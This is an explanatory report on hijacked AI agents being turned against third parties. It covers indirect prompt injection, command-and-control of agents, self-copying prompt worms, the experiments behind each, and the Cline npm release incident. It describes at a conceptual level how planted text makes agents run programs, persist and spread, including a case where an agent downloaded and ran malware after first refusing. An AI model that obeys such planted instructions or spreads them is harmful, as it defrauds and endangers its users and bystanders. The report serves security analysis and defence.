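# Hijacked AI agents used to attack third parties, and the gap between misuse testing and security testing

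## What is a hijacked AI agent, and when is it used against others?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks for a user with tools such as email, a web browser or a computer's command line. In agent hijacking, an outsider hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them instead of, or as well as, doing the user's task. Researchers have studied the problem since early 2023. The obvious victim is the user, whose files and accounts the agent can reach. But an agent that can send messages and run programs can also harm people who have nothing to do with it, and an attacker may hijack the user's agent only to reach those people.

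### Instructions and data in one stream

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as a system that takes in information from its environment, keeps track of its state across turns, plans and carries out sequences of actions, and changes its environment by using tools or messaging other agents. Without that last ability, a hijack would matter much less to outsiders, because a chatbot with no tools can hurt someone only if a person acts on its text.

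Agents have many tools available. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026 for a single connection standard, the Model Context Protocol, a growing share of which take actions. Agents also tend to have wide permissions, because they are of little use otherwise. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the AI company Perplexity's response to a US government inquiry, lists file systems, databases, login credentials, code execution and financial transactions among the things an agent often needs.

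Hijacking exploits a weakness in how a language model receives its input. The model processes one continuous sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), which includes the developer's instructions, the user's request, the earlier conversation and the web page the agent has just fetched. Developers label these parts and train the model to rank them by authority, so that it should use text from a tool as information but never follow it as instructions.

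In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether the labels work. They wrapped identical passages in different labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Since the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the trace that each label leaves. Then they gave the model text that sounded like a user's request but carried the label for tool output. The classifier mostly classified it as user text. This shows what information is present inside the model but doesn't prove that the model uses it, so a second result matters more. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

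*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, is more pessimistic. It compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by making the database treat such input strictly as data. They can't do the same with a language model, because it only predicts the next token. The experiments by Ye and colleagues are slightly more encouraging, since they show that labels do have some effect, although an attacker's choice of words can override it.

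Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named the attack indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing, trying to talk a model out of its restrictions. Greshake and colleagues studied what happens when someone else's text reaches the model while an innocent user is working with it. They built a chat assistant with mock tools for searching, reading and sending email, and looking up contacts. The tools returned prepared content, and nothing reached a real system. The researchers also tried Microsoft's Bing Chat, with instructions hidden in a web page that they opened on their own computer. Planted text steered the model in both settings, which showed that the attack was possible, but the paper did not report how often it worked.

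The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the term "agent hijacking". CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first released in January 2025, defines it as a type of indirect prompt injection that causes an agent to take unintended, harmful actions. A later CAISI post, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, treats "agent hijacking" and "indirect prompt injection" as synonyms, which blurs the difference between an attempted attack and a successful one. It is more useful to call the planted instructions the injection and to say that a hijack has happened once the agent pursues the attacker's task. Neither CAISI definition specifies who is harmed, though the later one gives the theft of the user's data and the running of malicious code as examples.

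### Four parties and a phishing email

One task CAISI wrote for its own tests targets people other than the user. The planted text tells the agent to send a personalised email to everyone the user has a meeting with, containing a link that supposedly leads to the meeting notes and that the attacker could control. This is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to get someone to open a malicious page or hand over a password. CAISI frequently got a test agent to do it.

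In an ordinary office, the attack involves four parties. The attacker plants a message where the agent will read it, for instance by emailing the user, and needs no password or access to the agent to do so. The user, say a project manager, asks the agent to go through the morning's mail and list what needs an answer. The agent reads the planted message with the rest of the mail, then collects names from the calendar and emails each person from the project manager's account, which the project manager never asked it to do. The third parties are the people on the calendar. Each of them gets an email about a real upcoming meeting, sent from the account of the person they are due to meet.

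When a hijacked agent attacks a third party, an attacker is directing it against the wishes of everyone legitimately involved. This differs from a user asking a model for phishing emails, and from an agent going wrong with no attacker involved.

There is also the deployer, the organisation that runs the agent and gives it access to the mail system. Surapani and colleagues divide authority over an agent's actions into layers: the user, the deployer, the main agent, any sub-agents, and the tools. The people on the calendar are not in any layer, which is reasonable because they authorise nothing. But this means a fairly thorough account of an agent's security can leave out the people who are harmed.

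### Harm to the user, harm to others, and spread

A hijacked agent can harm its user by sending private files to the attacker or running a malicious program on the user's machine. It can also harm a third party, as in the phishing case. The hijack can spread if the agent passes the planted instructions to other agents and they carry them out.

Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this kind of spread on a small scale in 2023. Their mock email assistant read a poisoned message, looked up the user's contacts and forwarded the message to them, where other assistants might read it. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a self-copying attack on an isolated network of unmodified copies of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, using five different language models. The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials and travelled as many as five hops from agent to agent with no further help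 from the attacker. The chains weakened mainly because the models garbled the text as they repeated it.

One hijack can produce all three outcomes. The project manager loses standing with colleagues, the colleagues may lose their passwords, and if a colleague's assistant reads the email first, the attack may spread to it. Stealing an inbox also affects both the user and others, because it contains other people's messages. But the outcomes occur separately often enough to be worth distinguishing. For example, a user whose agent sends phishing emails may lose no data or money, and may not find out for some time. The focus here is harm to third parties and spread to other agents, with theft from the user included mainly for comparison.

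### The confused deputy

Two older ideas from computer security partly explain hijacked agents. One is the confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates other programs into runnable form, had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Customers could name a file to receive optional debugging output. Tymshare's billing records were in the compiler's directory, and one customer gave the billing file's name. The operating system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write there. It was, so the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

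Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its own licence and the customer's, and no way to keep them separate. The remedy was a "capability", a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The compiler would write debugging output only with a token from the customer, and a customer with no right to the billing file would have no token for it.

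A hijacked agent is similar. It holds authority from its user and its deployer, and an attacker who has none uses the agent's. *DelegateGuard* (2026) describes this as the classic problem arriving by a new route, through the content that the user asked the agent to read. Surapani and colleagues see two other differences. The decision comes from a model whose output varies with its input in ways nobody can fully predict, and the authority is spread across people, agents and services instead of sitting in one program.

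The two cases differ over permission. At Tymshare, the customer got round a clear rule that he could not write to a particular file. In the phishing case it is hard to find a broken rule, because the project manager is allowed to email the people on the calendar and the assistant has mail access for that sort of job. *Silent Egress* (2026), which concerns agents that leak data after reading a web page, describes the classical problem as uncertainty about whom the deputy serves, and the problem with agents as uncertainty about what the principal meant. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the confused deputy more strictly, as an agent that fetches something for a genuine user that the agent may access but the user may not, such as a list of everyone's salaries. The phishing hijack does not meet that definition.

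This limits Hardy's remedy. Without a token for sending mail, an agent could not send the phishing emails. An agent that only summarises mail doesn't need that token, but one that answers mail does.

Writers disagree somewhat about how far this remedy applies to AI agents. David C argues that developers can fix a classical confused deputy but can only reduce the risk and damage from a language model, which is "inherently confusable." Surapani and colleagues hold that a system built strictly on capabilities would leave no stray authority to exploit, though they found no agent framework built that way throughout. Both could be right, because capabilities limit what a confused agent can reach without making the model less confused.

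The victim in Hardy's example was Tymshare, which owned both the compiler and the file. His idea concerns authority inside a system. It explains how an attacker gains the use of an agent, but it is little help in understanding the harm the agent then does to people outside the system.

### The botnet

The other idea is the botnet. NIST's glossary entry *Botnet* describes a criminal who infects many people's computers and controls them remotely as a network of "bots". The computers' owners are usually bystanders, and so are many of the victims, for instance when the bots all flood one website with traffic until it fails. The botnet is therefore a better guide than the confused deputy to how strangers are harmed.

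The term "agent botnet" now has two meanings. In the one described in *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), the attacker uses the hijacked agent only to install software that gives them control of the machine the agent runs on. The machine then becomes an ordinary bot, which the attacker uses for the same purposes as in older botnets: ransom, cryptocurrency mining, and flooding attacks on others.

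In *Agent Commander*, a demonstration published by the security blog Embrace The Red in March 2026, the agent itself is the bot. Three kinds of hijacked agent checked in regularly for new tasks with a central server, known in security as command and control. The orders were in plain language, and each agent worked out the steps. The comparison with a conventional bot is imperfect, because a conventional bot runs whatever code it receives and these agents were less dependable. Some carried out only part of their orders, one stopped following them after a while, and another flagged the planted instructions when it summarised its notes for the day. Embrace The Red predicts that attackers will lose exact control over what their agents do. The prediction is based on only a handful of agents, but it fits with the garbled copies in *AgentWorm*. This loss of control may not protect third parties,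 because the attacker may also be unable to stop the attack.

The phishing case also differs from a botnet in scale. A botnet is powerful because it is large, while the phishing case needs only one agent with one mailbox and a calendar. It doesn't need a command channel either, because the planted message contains all the instructions, and the agent can return to summarising mail once it has sent the emails. A defender who looks for machines that repeatedly connect to the same server would therefore miss the attack.

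### What an attacker gains

One reason to hijack someone else's agent, when anybody can send a phishing email, is its permissions. The agent is already logged in to the mail system, the calendar and whatever else its user works with, so the attacker doesn't have to break into any of them.

A hijacked agent also lets the attacker use its user's reputation. People are much less wary of a link from a colleague they are meeting that afternoon than of one from a stranger. For an attacker who wants to harm third parties, this reputation may well be the most valuable thing the agent provides, and it is hard to buy.

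A hijacked agent also gives the attacker a computing budget, because the user or the deployer pays to run the model. One of the attacks Zhang and colleagues tested did nothing except use up processor time and paid model usage. The model can do skilled work for the attacker too. Greshake and colleagues found in 2023 that they could state a goal, such as getting a person to follow a link, and leave the model to work out how to persuade that person.

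Finally, hijacking an agent distances the attacker from the crime. Surapani and colleagues trace a case in which a user asks an agent to summarise invoices, a message in the inbox requests an additional action such as a payment, and the agent passes the job to a second agent that handles finance. The payment service receives a valid credential and carries out the order. It can verify who is calling, but it can't tell that a stranger's text prompted the call. Li and colleagues add that when several agents pass work between them, it becomes hard to trace responsibility to any one of them. A colleague who opens the link in the phishing email and later checks who sent it will find the project manager listed as the sender in the mail records.

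## What have researchers shown hijacked agents can do to third parties?

Researchers have publicly shown that a stranger can take lasting control of someone else's agent, and that planted instructions can copy themselves from one agent to the next. They have shown much less about what an attacker could then do to third parties. In most of the demonstrations, the hijacked agent acted on its own user's computer or mailbox, and the researchers listed attacks on other people only as possible next steps. When a demonstration reached agents beyond the first user's, the researchers had set up those agents for the purpose.

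Researchers have obvious reasons not to test these attacks on real victims. Having a hijacked agent send phishing emails to strangers would probably be illegal, and a self-copying attack might spread further than intended. The lack of real victims is therefore poor evidence that the attacks would fail, but it does mean that a title with words like "worm" or "botnet" can suggest much more than the researchers ran.

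### Agents under an attacker's command

In October 2024, security researcher Johann Rehberger attacked Claude Computer Use, a beta feature that Anthropic had released a few days earlier to let the Claude model operate a computer by looking at screenshots and running commands. Rehberger described the attack in *ZombAIs*, on the blog Embrace The Red. When Claude opened a web page that Rehberger had written, it refused the first couple of attempts, citing untrusted addresses, but a plainer request worked. Claude downloaded a program from the page, searched for the file when it couldn't find it, and ran it. The program connected to Rehberger's command server and gave Rehberger remote control of the machine.

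The agent was not involved after that. An attacker with that kind of access could then attack other people, but Rehberger stopped there. Anthropic had already warned users about the risk, and TechRadar's *Claude AI and other systems could be vulnerable to worrying command prompt* quotes its advice to isolate Claude from sensitive data and actions. Neither account mentions a fix. According to Embrace The Red's *ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands*, Rehberger later used the same planted text against OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, with the same result, and shared the attack with its makers.

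By February 2026 researchers were commanding the agent itself. The AI security company HiddenLayer tested OpenClaw, the open-source assistant that AgentWorm also targeted. In *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw*, McCauley, Schulz and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks the agent to summarise a web page. The agent follows text planted in the page and runs a command without asking the user. The command saves instructions that OpenClaw rereads every 30 minutes. The agent then repeatedly checks the attacker's server for tasks and carries them out. In the demonstration, it sent off the keys and tokens the user had stored for other services.

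Some of those tokens are for messaging apps, so an attacker might be able to use them to write to other people in the user's name. HiddenLayer's researchers did not try this. They demonstrated theft from the user and a command channel through which an attacker could send more harmful instructions.

MITRE (2026), a US non-profit organisation that catalogues attack techniques, included the case in an investigation of OpenClaw. McCauley and colleagues report no reply to this attack from OpenClaw's developers, but note that the software warns new users that it is insecure and then leaves several unsafe settings on. A day after McCauley and colleagues' post, Underhill (2026) reported in *OpenClaw or Open Door?* that the security company Zenity had built a similar lasting backdoor into OpenClaw, also without exploiting a software flaw. The developers have fixed some of the problems found later.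 Security Boulevard's *compromise openclaw with prompt injections in message objects* (2026) describes several ways that instructions the victim could not see made OpenClaw run an attacker's code, and reports a fix in version 2026.4.23.

In HiddenLayer's post, McCauley and colleagues also call Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post and reply to each other, a "nearly perfect distributed botnet service." They argue that an attacker who put an effective injection in a popular forum there would at once have access to potentially millions of bots. They did not test this, and the number looks far too high. It seems to be based on Moltbook's count of more than 1.5 million registered agents. A registered account need not be a running agent, and many may have been people, since Moltbook could not verify who was signing up, as the post notes. Each agent would also have to come across the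 injection and obey it. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues cite project telemetry from April 2026 that put OpenClaw's active instances at a little over 40,000, though hijacking that many would still be a serious problem.

Rehberger's Agent Commander followed on 16 March 2026 and showed three related agents being hijacked. OpenClaw was hijacked by an email, without any action by its user, Kimi Claw by a document it read, and NanoClaw by a website it visited. Embrace The Red shows the agents following commands to explore the machine they ran on and, in one case, to open an Outlook inbox, take a screenshot and upload it.

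The post also lists what an attacker might request next. Several of these actions involve third parties: running social media campaigns, committing click fraud, watching other people's websites, and breaking into more machines on a network. Rehberger demonstrated none of them in the post. An agent that can open a mailbox and upload a picture of it can presumably post on social media too, so these actions probably require little additional ability. But a model might refuse to defraud a stranger even after obeying an order to take a screenshot, and the demonstration did not test this.

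Rehberger found that Claude Opus 4.6, then a recent model, was better at catching the attacks, although "after some testing, reliable bypasses can be found." NanoClaw was far easier to attack. It did not specify a model, so it fell back on a very old one, which Rehberger thinks was Claude Sonnet 3.5. People who run agents also often assign a cheaper, weaker model to routine background checks, which are where an attacker's standing orders are likely to be. A given user may therefore not have the security of the best available model. Rehberger has not released the tool widely, and the post includes no response from the makers of the three agents.

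### Spread among the agents in one application

An attacker could avoid hijacking agents one at a time by using an injection that copies itself from one agent to the next. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) tested this within single applications that divide their work among several agents. One agent might read documents while another queries a database and a third writes code. Only the agent that reads documents sees text from outside, so an injection has to spread from it to reach the others.

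Lee and Tiwari simulated such chains with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They planted instructions in synthetic emails and PDFs, and in web text altered only within the simulation. The instructions told each agent to pass them on. For comparison, they also used instructions that did not copy themselves.

Copying usually made attacks more successful. When every agent could see the whole conversation, it raised the success rate of scams, malicious links and false content by about 14% with GPT-4o and roughly tripled it with GPT-3.5 Turbo. When each agent saw only part of the conversation, attacks succeeded about 20% less often, but the version without copying struggled to get past two agents. Data theft, which needs at least three agents to cooperate, was an exception. In longer chains with a shared conversation, the version without copying did somewhat better, probably because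 copying gave the agents another task they could fail at.

None of this reached a third party, because the agents all belonged to one application and the malicious link would have gone to the user. Lee and Tiwari's other experiment came closer. They simulated a town of 10 to 50 agents that met in random pairs to talk, with one agent compromised from the start. All the agents were compromised within about five turns in the smallest town and about 11 in the largest. The researchers compromised the first agent by overwriting its instructions directly, so the experiment did not test how an outsider would get in. The spread also depended on the agents' memory system rating the planted message as important. In a version where that did not happen, the infection died out after three turns.

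Lee and Tiwari argue that stronger models are not inherently safer. GPT-4o was better than GPT-3.5 Turbo at recognising the planted text, but once compromised it carried out the attacker's task more accurately. The argument is plausible and worth remembering when a new model has a lower rate of hijacks, but it is based on two old models from one company. The researchers' initial tests on Claude gave similar results, but they did not finish them because of the cost.

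Lee and Tiwari found a defence that stopped every attack they tried. It combined a special mark on text from other agents with a label naming the sender. Neither part worked well alone. The mark alone blocked every attack at first, but an adapted attack got through 76% of the time. They acknowledge that attacks written by software might get past defences that stopped their handwritten ones. No product was involved, so no vendor was responsible.

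### An email worm

*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) introduced Morris II in March 2024, a worm designed to spread between different people's AI assistants. It is named after the Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988. Morris II uses what the paper calls an adversarial self-replicating prompt, a text that makes a model both repeat the text in its output and do something harmful. The simplest form is G(x) → x, where G is the model and x is the text. Unlike an ordinary injection, which affects only one model, the prompt is copied into the output and can affect the next model that reads it.

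The worm relies on the way many email assistants keep old emails in a searchable store and fetch the most relevant ones for each new draft, so that it fits the user's past correspondence. A poisoned email can sit in that store until the assistant fetches it. The draft then contains a copy of the poisoned email's instructions, along with private details from the other fetched emails. Once the message is sent, the recipient's assistant stores it in turn.

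This affects third parties because the recipient's assistant becomes a new carrier, and the private details may belong to anyone who has ever written to the user. The attacker gains rather little. In the revised version of the study, Cohen and colleagues explain that the planted text influences what the assistant writes but not where the email goes, so the stolen details go to the user's acquaintances rather than the attacker. They describe the aim as embarrassing people, or spreading spam and propaganda. The original study also included a version hidden in an image, which spammed its recipients and spread by a different mechanism.

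How fast the worm spread depended on the set-up. The original tests used GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, with 50 emails from one author's academic account. The worm would have infected a new assistant once in every two to 20 emails, depending mainly on how many old emails the assistant fetched. For the revision, Cohen and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Flash and 2,000 emails from 20 employees of Enron, the failed energy company whose mail is now a standard research dataset. With 20 emails fetched each time, about one in five replies carried both the worm and some private data. The rate was similar when the assistant expanded a user's draft, but lower when it wrote emails from only a subject line, because it fetched the poisoned message less often.

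The version that appeared at a 2025 security conference, *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), reports a more dramatic result, with each infected client compromising 20 new ones within the first one to three days. That rate depends on how much mail people send as well as on the attack.

Cohen and colleagues also tested how well the worm's text survived repeated copying. In simulated chains of 20 employees, more than 90% of the copies were still intact and working up to the eleventh hop. By the twentieth, the share fell to between 40% and 80%, depending on how much other text the model had to read. In a comparison of four models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet copied the worm almost perfectly through all 20 hops, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell to 64%. In this test, models that followed instructions more accurately spread the worm more reliably, which fits what Lee and Tiwari found. The simulations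 assumed that every assistant fetched the poisoned email, but in the other tests that was often the step that failed.

The worm also depends on users sending drafts without reading them, or on assistants sending mail on their own. In the revised version, the assistant writes a draft for the user to send, and the copied instructions are visible in it, so anyone who read it first would notice something strange. Unread or automatic sending was a strong assumption for most email software in 2024, but it is a weaker one for agents like OpenClaw, whose appeal is that they act without supervision.

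Cohen and colleagues call the Morris II worm "zero-click." *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (August 2026) notes that although the recipient does not have to open an attachment or follow a link, the software must still store, fetch and process the message automatically. The review treats Morris II as a proof that such a worm is feasible and says no one has observed it on public email systems.

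Cohen and colleagues ran all their tests in a laboratory, with an email client they had written. They reported the findings to OpenAI and Google, and later to the makers of LangChain, a software library they had used to build the client. They had not yet received responses when they revised the paper. They may since have tested the worm on at least one real product. An article on the website Starlog mentions a full demonstration on Google's Gemini Workspace among the researchers' published files, but gives no results.

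### From one developer's machine to another

In the summer of 2025, Rehberger found flaws in several coding agents that let planted text run any program on the developer's machine. Embrace The Red's *AgentHopper*, from that August, describes his attempt to build a virus from these flaws. The virus worked across four commercial agents: GitHub Copilot, Amp Code, Amazon Q Developer and AWS Kiro.

Rehberger's program spread through source code, which developers keep in shared repositories, downloading each other's changes many times a day. When a hijacked agent ran the program, it planted the same instructions in the developer's other repositories and uploaded them to GitHub. If a colleague downloaded one of these projects and opened it with a coding agent, even one made by a different company, that agent would be hijacked too. The attack could plausibly reach people outside the user's organisation,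 since thousands of strangers can download a popular open-source project.

AgentHopper relies less on the model than Morris II does. It only has to fool the model once per machine, because a conventional program then copies the virus, so the model can't garble it. However, the virus depended on specific software flaws, which all the vendors concerned fixed after Rehberger reported them privately. Rehberger also recommends ordinary precautions, such as a passphrase on the keys that authorise uploads, which would have hindered the spread even before the fixes.

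The test put no outsiders at risk. Rehberger built in a switch that asked for approval before the program touched each repository, to keep it from spreading out of control. The post doesn't report a rate of spread, which would have meant little because a person had to approve each step.

### Worms on popular agents in 2026

The replications published in 2026 addressed some of the weaknesses in the earlier work. AgentWorm, by Zhang and colleagues, is the most thorough so far. Its overall success rate across five models was 63%, ranging from 40% of trials with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with Minimax-M2.5. None of the five models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

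A trial counted as a success only if the worm wrote itself into the new agent's configuration, ran its harmful task after a restart, and passed itself on. The infected agent could make up to three attempts, each with up to eight turns of conversation. This persistence helped, as the initial attempt succeeded against Kimi-K2.5 only 22% of the time. The attack succeeded in 82% of trials when an infected agent recommended a malicious add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace, compared with 51% for a link to a web page. In all 90 trials that tested whether the worm survived restarts, it remained in the agent's configuration through five of them.

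The harmful tasks targeted the infected agent's own host. The worm collected information about the machine, wasted its processing time, or opened a channel for further commands. As with Morris II, the harm to third parties is the infection itself.

An agent that refuses to run a worm's harmful command can still spread the worm to others. Kimi-K2.5 often refused the command even after the worm had got into its configuration, so the command ran in only 48% of trials, but the agent passed the worm on in 55%. Zhang and colleagues call such agents asymptomatic carriers, because their users come to little harm while the people the agents talk to are still exposed. A test that checked only the user's machine would count some of these cases as successful defences.

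Zhang and colleagues then estimated what the worm would do to a population of 40,000 agents. They assumed that every agent meets five others in each round of interaction. One infected agent then produces 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 new infections per round with the most compliant model, and 5 × 0.40 = 2 with the most resistant. They also assumed that owners clean up a fraction γ of the infected agents in every round. If k is the number of contacts and s is the success rate, the infected share of the population settles at

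1 − [−ln(1 − γ) / ln(1 + ks)].

Even a population of the most resistant agents ends up about 95% infected when owners clean up 5% of infections each round, and still 37% infected when they clean up half.

The success rate in this formula was measured, but the figure of five contacts was not, and the projection depends heavily on it. A personal assistant that talks only to its owner has no contacts, while one in a busy group chat may have dozens. At the higher cleaning rate, an outbreak among the most resistant agents would die out if each met fewer than 2.5 others per round. The model also treats the population as evenly mixed, but the agents are spread across many separate chats with few agents in common. The projection reasonably illustrates what could happen in a dense network of agents, but it is not a forecast for OpenClaw.

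Zhang and colleagues found that OpenClaw's sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the machine, stopped the attack completely. None of the public configurations they examined enabled the controls needed to break the cycle. They also adapted the attack to Hermes Agent, an independently developed system, and got comparable results, so the problem does not seem to be specific to OpenClaw's code.

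*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) describes a worm that spread between different agent systems over three hops, without the attacker adjusting it for each system. They tested three open-source systems in a controlled environment. An agent with few permissions could also pass the attacker's instructions to one with many, because agents tend to treat messages from other agents as part of their task. This matters for third parties because the agent an attacker can reach most easily may not be the one that can do the most damage.

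Zha and Wang also report that a worm can survive when agents summarise and paraphrase each other's messages, which had degraded the text in some of the AgentWorm chains. If so, paraphrasing is less dependable at stopping worms than the earlier results suggested. The finding is hard to assess for now, because the paper withholds the names of the systems and much of the detail, and sometimes gives only "high" or "lower" instead of a success rate. Zha and Wang withheld the information because they had notified the maintainers but were still waiting for fixes when they published in May 2026.

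*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that brings its own language model and uses it to break into machines on a contained network. The worm doesn't hijack anyone's agent, so defences against planted text wouldn't stop it.

### Reliability, scale and cost

Rehberger and HiddenLayer each report a single successful demonstration of command and control, which is enough to show that such an attack is possible. Neither gives the number of attempts, so we can't tell how often a similar attack would work. Rehberger mentions a success rate of about 50% for future attacks, but labels it a random number. The studies of self-copying attacks do give rates, but these vary so much with the model, the route and the amount of text in view that no single rate is a fair summary.

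The age of the models also limits these results. The Morris II and Prompt Infection figures come from models of 2023 and 2024, and the five models in AgentWorm are at least nine months old. Rehberger's experience with Opus 4.6 gives some support to the idea that newer models resist better. But in the older studies, better models copied the planted text more faithfully, and people are now giving agents far more freedom to act. The published demonstrations aren't enough to tell whether the overall risk to third parties is rising or falling.

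The largest group of agents in any of these experiments was Lee and Tiwari's town of 50. The longest chain was the 20 simulated hops of Morris II. AgentWorm's chains reached five hops, the most the researchers tested. The figures in the thousands and millions are all projections. None of these experiments included a defender trying to stop the attack while it was under way, such as a platform that deletes the poisoned posts or a mail provider that notices identical text in thousands of messages. Rehberger expects GitHub and security companies to be able to detect widespread infections quickly.

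There is even less evidence about cost. Finding a working injection is presumably the main expense, and Rehberger's "after some testing" could mean an afternoon or a month. Running the attack on someone else's model should be cheap, which would favour attackers who reuse one injection against many agents, as Rehberger did with Claude Computer Use and OpenHands. But none of the demonstrations compares the cost with that of a phishing campaign or a rented botnet.

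There is good evidence that attackers can command agents and decent evidence that injections can spread. Perhaps the most surprising thing about this research is that hardly anyone has tested an attack in a realistic product on someone other than its user, even a made-up person. CAISI's phishing task comes closer than any demonstration in the table below.

| Demonstration | Researchers | Was an agent under command? | Did it act on an outsider? | Was any outsider real? |
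|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZombAIs, October 2024 | Embrace The Red | No, the attacker controlled the machine through a separate program | No | No |
| OpenClaw backdoor, February 2026 | McCauley and colleagues | Yes | No, it leaked the user's own keys | No |
| Agent Commander, March 2026 | Embrace The Red | Yes, three kinds of agent | No, the post only lists such tasks | No |
| Prompt Infection, October 2024 | Lee and Tiwari | No, the planted text held all the orders | Only on other agents in a simulated town | No |
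| Morris II, March 2024 | Cohen and colleagues | No, the planted text held all the orders | Yes, it passed private data and the worm to correspondents | No, though the stored emails were real |
| AgentHopper, August 2025 | Embrace The Red | No, a fixed program did the copying | Yes, by design, through shared code | No, the researcher approved each repository |
| AgentWorm, March 2026 | Zhang and colleagues | Yes, in one of three versions | Yes, it infected other agents | No, all the agents were on a test network |
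| Cross-platform worm, May 2026 | Zha and Wang | No, the worm ran without further orders | Yes, it infected other agents | No, all the agents were in a test environment |

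## Have hijacked agents been used in real attacks?

One real attack on outsiders very probably began with a hijacked agent. In February 2026 someone published an unauthorised version of Cline, a popular AI coding tool, and developers downloaded it thousands of times. The attacker seems to have gained the ability to publish it by hijacking an agent that sorted Cline's bug reports. Few other cases are confirmed. People have planted a lot of text aimed at AI agents on the web, some of it plainly criminal, but there seem to be no confirmed reports up to early December 2026 of hijacked agents sending spam, defrauding strangers or flooding websites with traffic. The lack of reports is less reassuring if such attacks would be hard to notice.

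### The Cline release

Cline is open-source software developed publicly on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an "issue" to report a bug or request a feature. On 21 December 2025 the maintainers set up an agent, running Anthropic's Claude model, to read and respond to new issues. The agent could also run commands. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) acknowledges that a stranger could therefore plant instructions in an issue, have the agent carry them out, and from there reach the credentials Cline used to publish its software.

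Security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw within days and reported it to Cline on 1 January. Khan (2026) writes in *Clinejection* that three more attempts to reach the company over the next five weeks yielded only a ticket number. Khan published the details on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent about half an hour later, by which time the flaw had been open for seven weeks. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models available at the time, and obeyed the planted instructions every time Khan tested it on a copy of the project.

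Cline then replaced the credentials that the flaw had exposed, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which developers download JavaScript packages, and left the exposed one working. On 17 February someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The program was identical to the previous version, but installing it also installed OpenClaw, the open-source agent that several of the laboratory attacks had targeted. Cline withdrew the release after about eight hours.

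Cline was both the user and the deployer of the hijacked agent, so the developers who downloaded the release were third parties. The agent never contacted them. It apparently gave an attacker a way to get a credential, which a person used against the developers almost three weeks later. Someone watching only the agent would have seen only that it ran a command on one of Cline's build machines.

### From the planted issue to the release

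Cline confirms that the flaw existed and that whoever published version 2.3.0 used the exposed token. Evidence that someone exploited the flaw with a planted issue comes from another security researcher, Michael Bargury. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) describes recovering a deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. An account with a name imitating GitHub's own automation had opened the issue on 28 January and put instructions for the agent in the title. About five minutes later, the account closed the issue and changed the title to "user error". The attacker had apparently copied the method from Khan, whose test project was publicly visible while he waited for Cline to reply.

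Khan had meanwhile been checking Cline's public build records. They showed unusual failures in the nightly release process between 31 January and 3 February, of a kind that Khan's published attack tool can leave behind. On 10 February an anonymous person emailed Khan and claimed to have working credentials for publishing Cline.

The rest is inference, because neither Khan nor Bargury produces a record of the agent obeying the issue of 28 January, and Cline describes what an attacker could have done without saying that anyone did it. Khan calls the agent "the most obvious path" for the intrusion and says that the publisher was "presumably" someone who had exploited the same flaw. Bargury states with high confidence that the account behind the issue also published the release, but the evidence for that link is mostly the order of events. A second person could have stolen the token, since Khan's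 method had been public for weeks and Bargury found three people trying related attacks on a test project run by another company, New Relic.

A planted issue still very likely led to the theft, since none of these accounts suggests another way the token could have leaked. It is less certain that the person who planted the recovered issue also published the release.

Bargury also thinks the attacker was probably a bug hunter giving a demonstration, because the added software was harmless in itself and the same account had attacked New Relic's project, which invited such attempts. If so, the best-documented real attack was partly a stunt, but the developers who received OpenClaw still had not agreed to it.

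### How many people it reached

*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that the security company StepSecurity, whose monitoring flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared, puts the number of downloads at about 4,000. That figure can include downloads by automated build systems and repeat downloads by one person or company, so it isn't a count of developers. A widely repeated headline, *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*, is accurate only if every download went to a different developer's computer. Microsoft, which can see some of what people install, reported only a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to the security news site The Hacker News (2026). Nobody seems to have published how many people were affected.

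Accounts also differ on how much harm the release did. Likhith considers OpenClaw dangerous to install without permission because it can run commands, read stored credentials and keep working in the background after a restart. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, another security company, told The Hacker News that the overall impact was low because the release installed OpenClaw without starting its background service. Plate has the stronger case on the actual damage, and none of the accounts reports a theft from anyone who installed the release.

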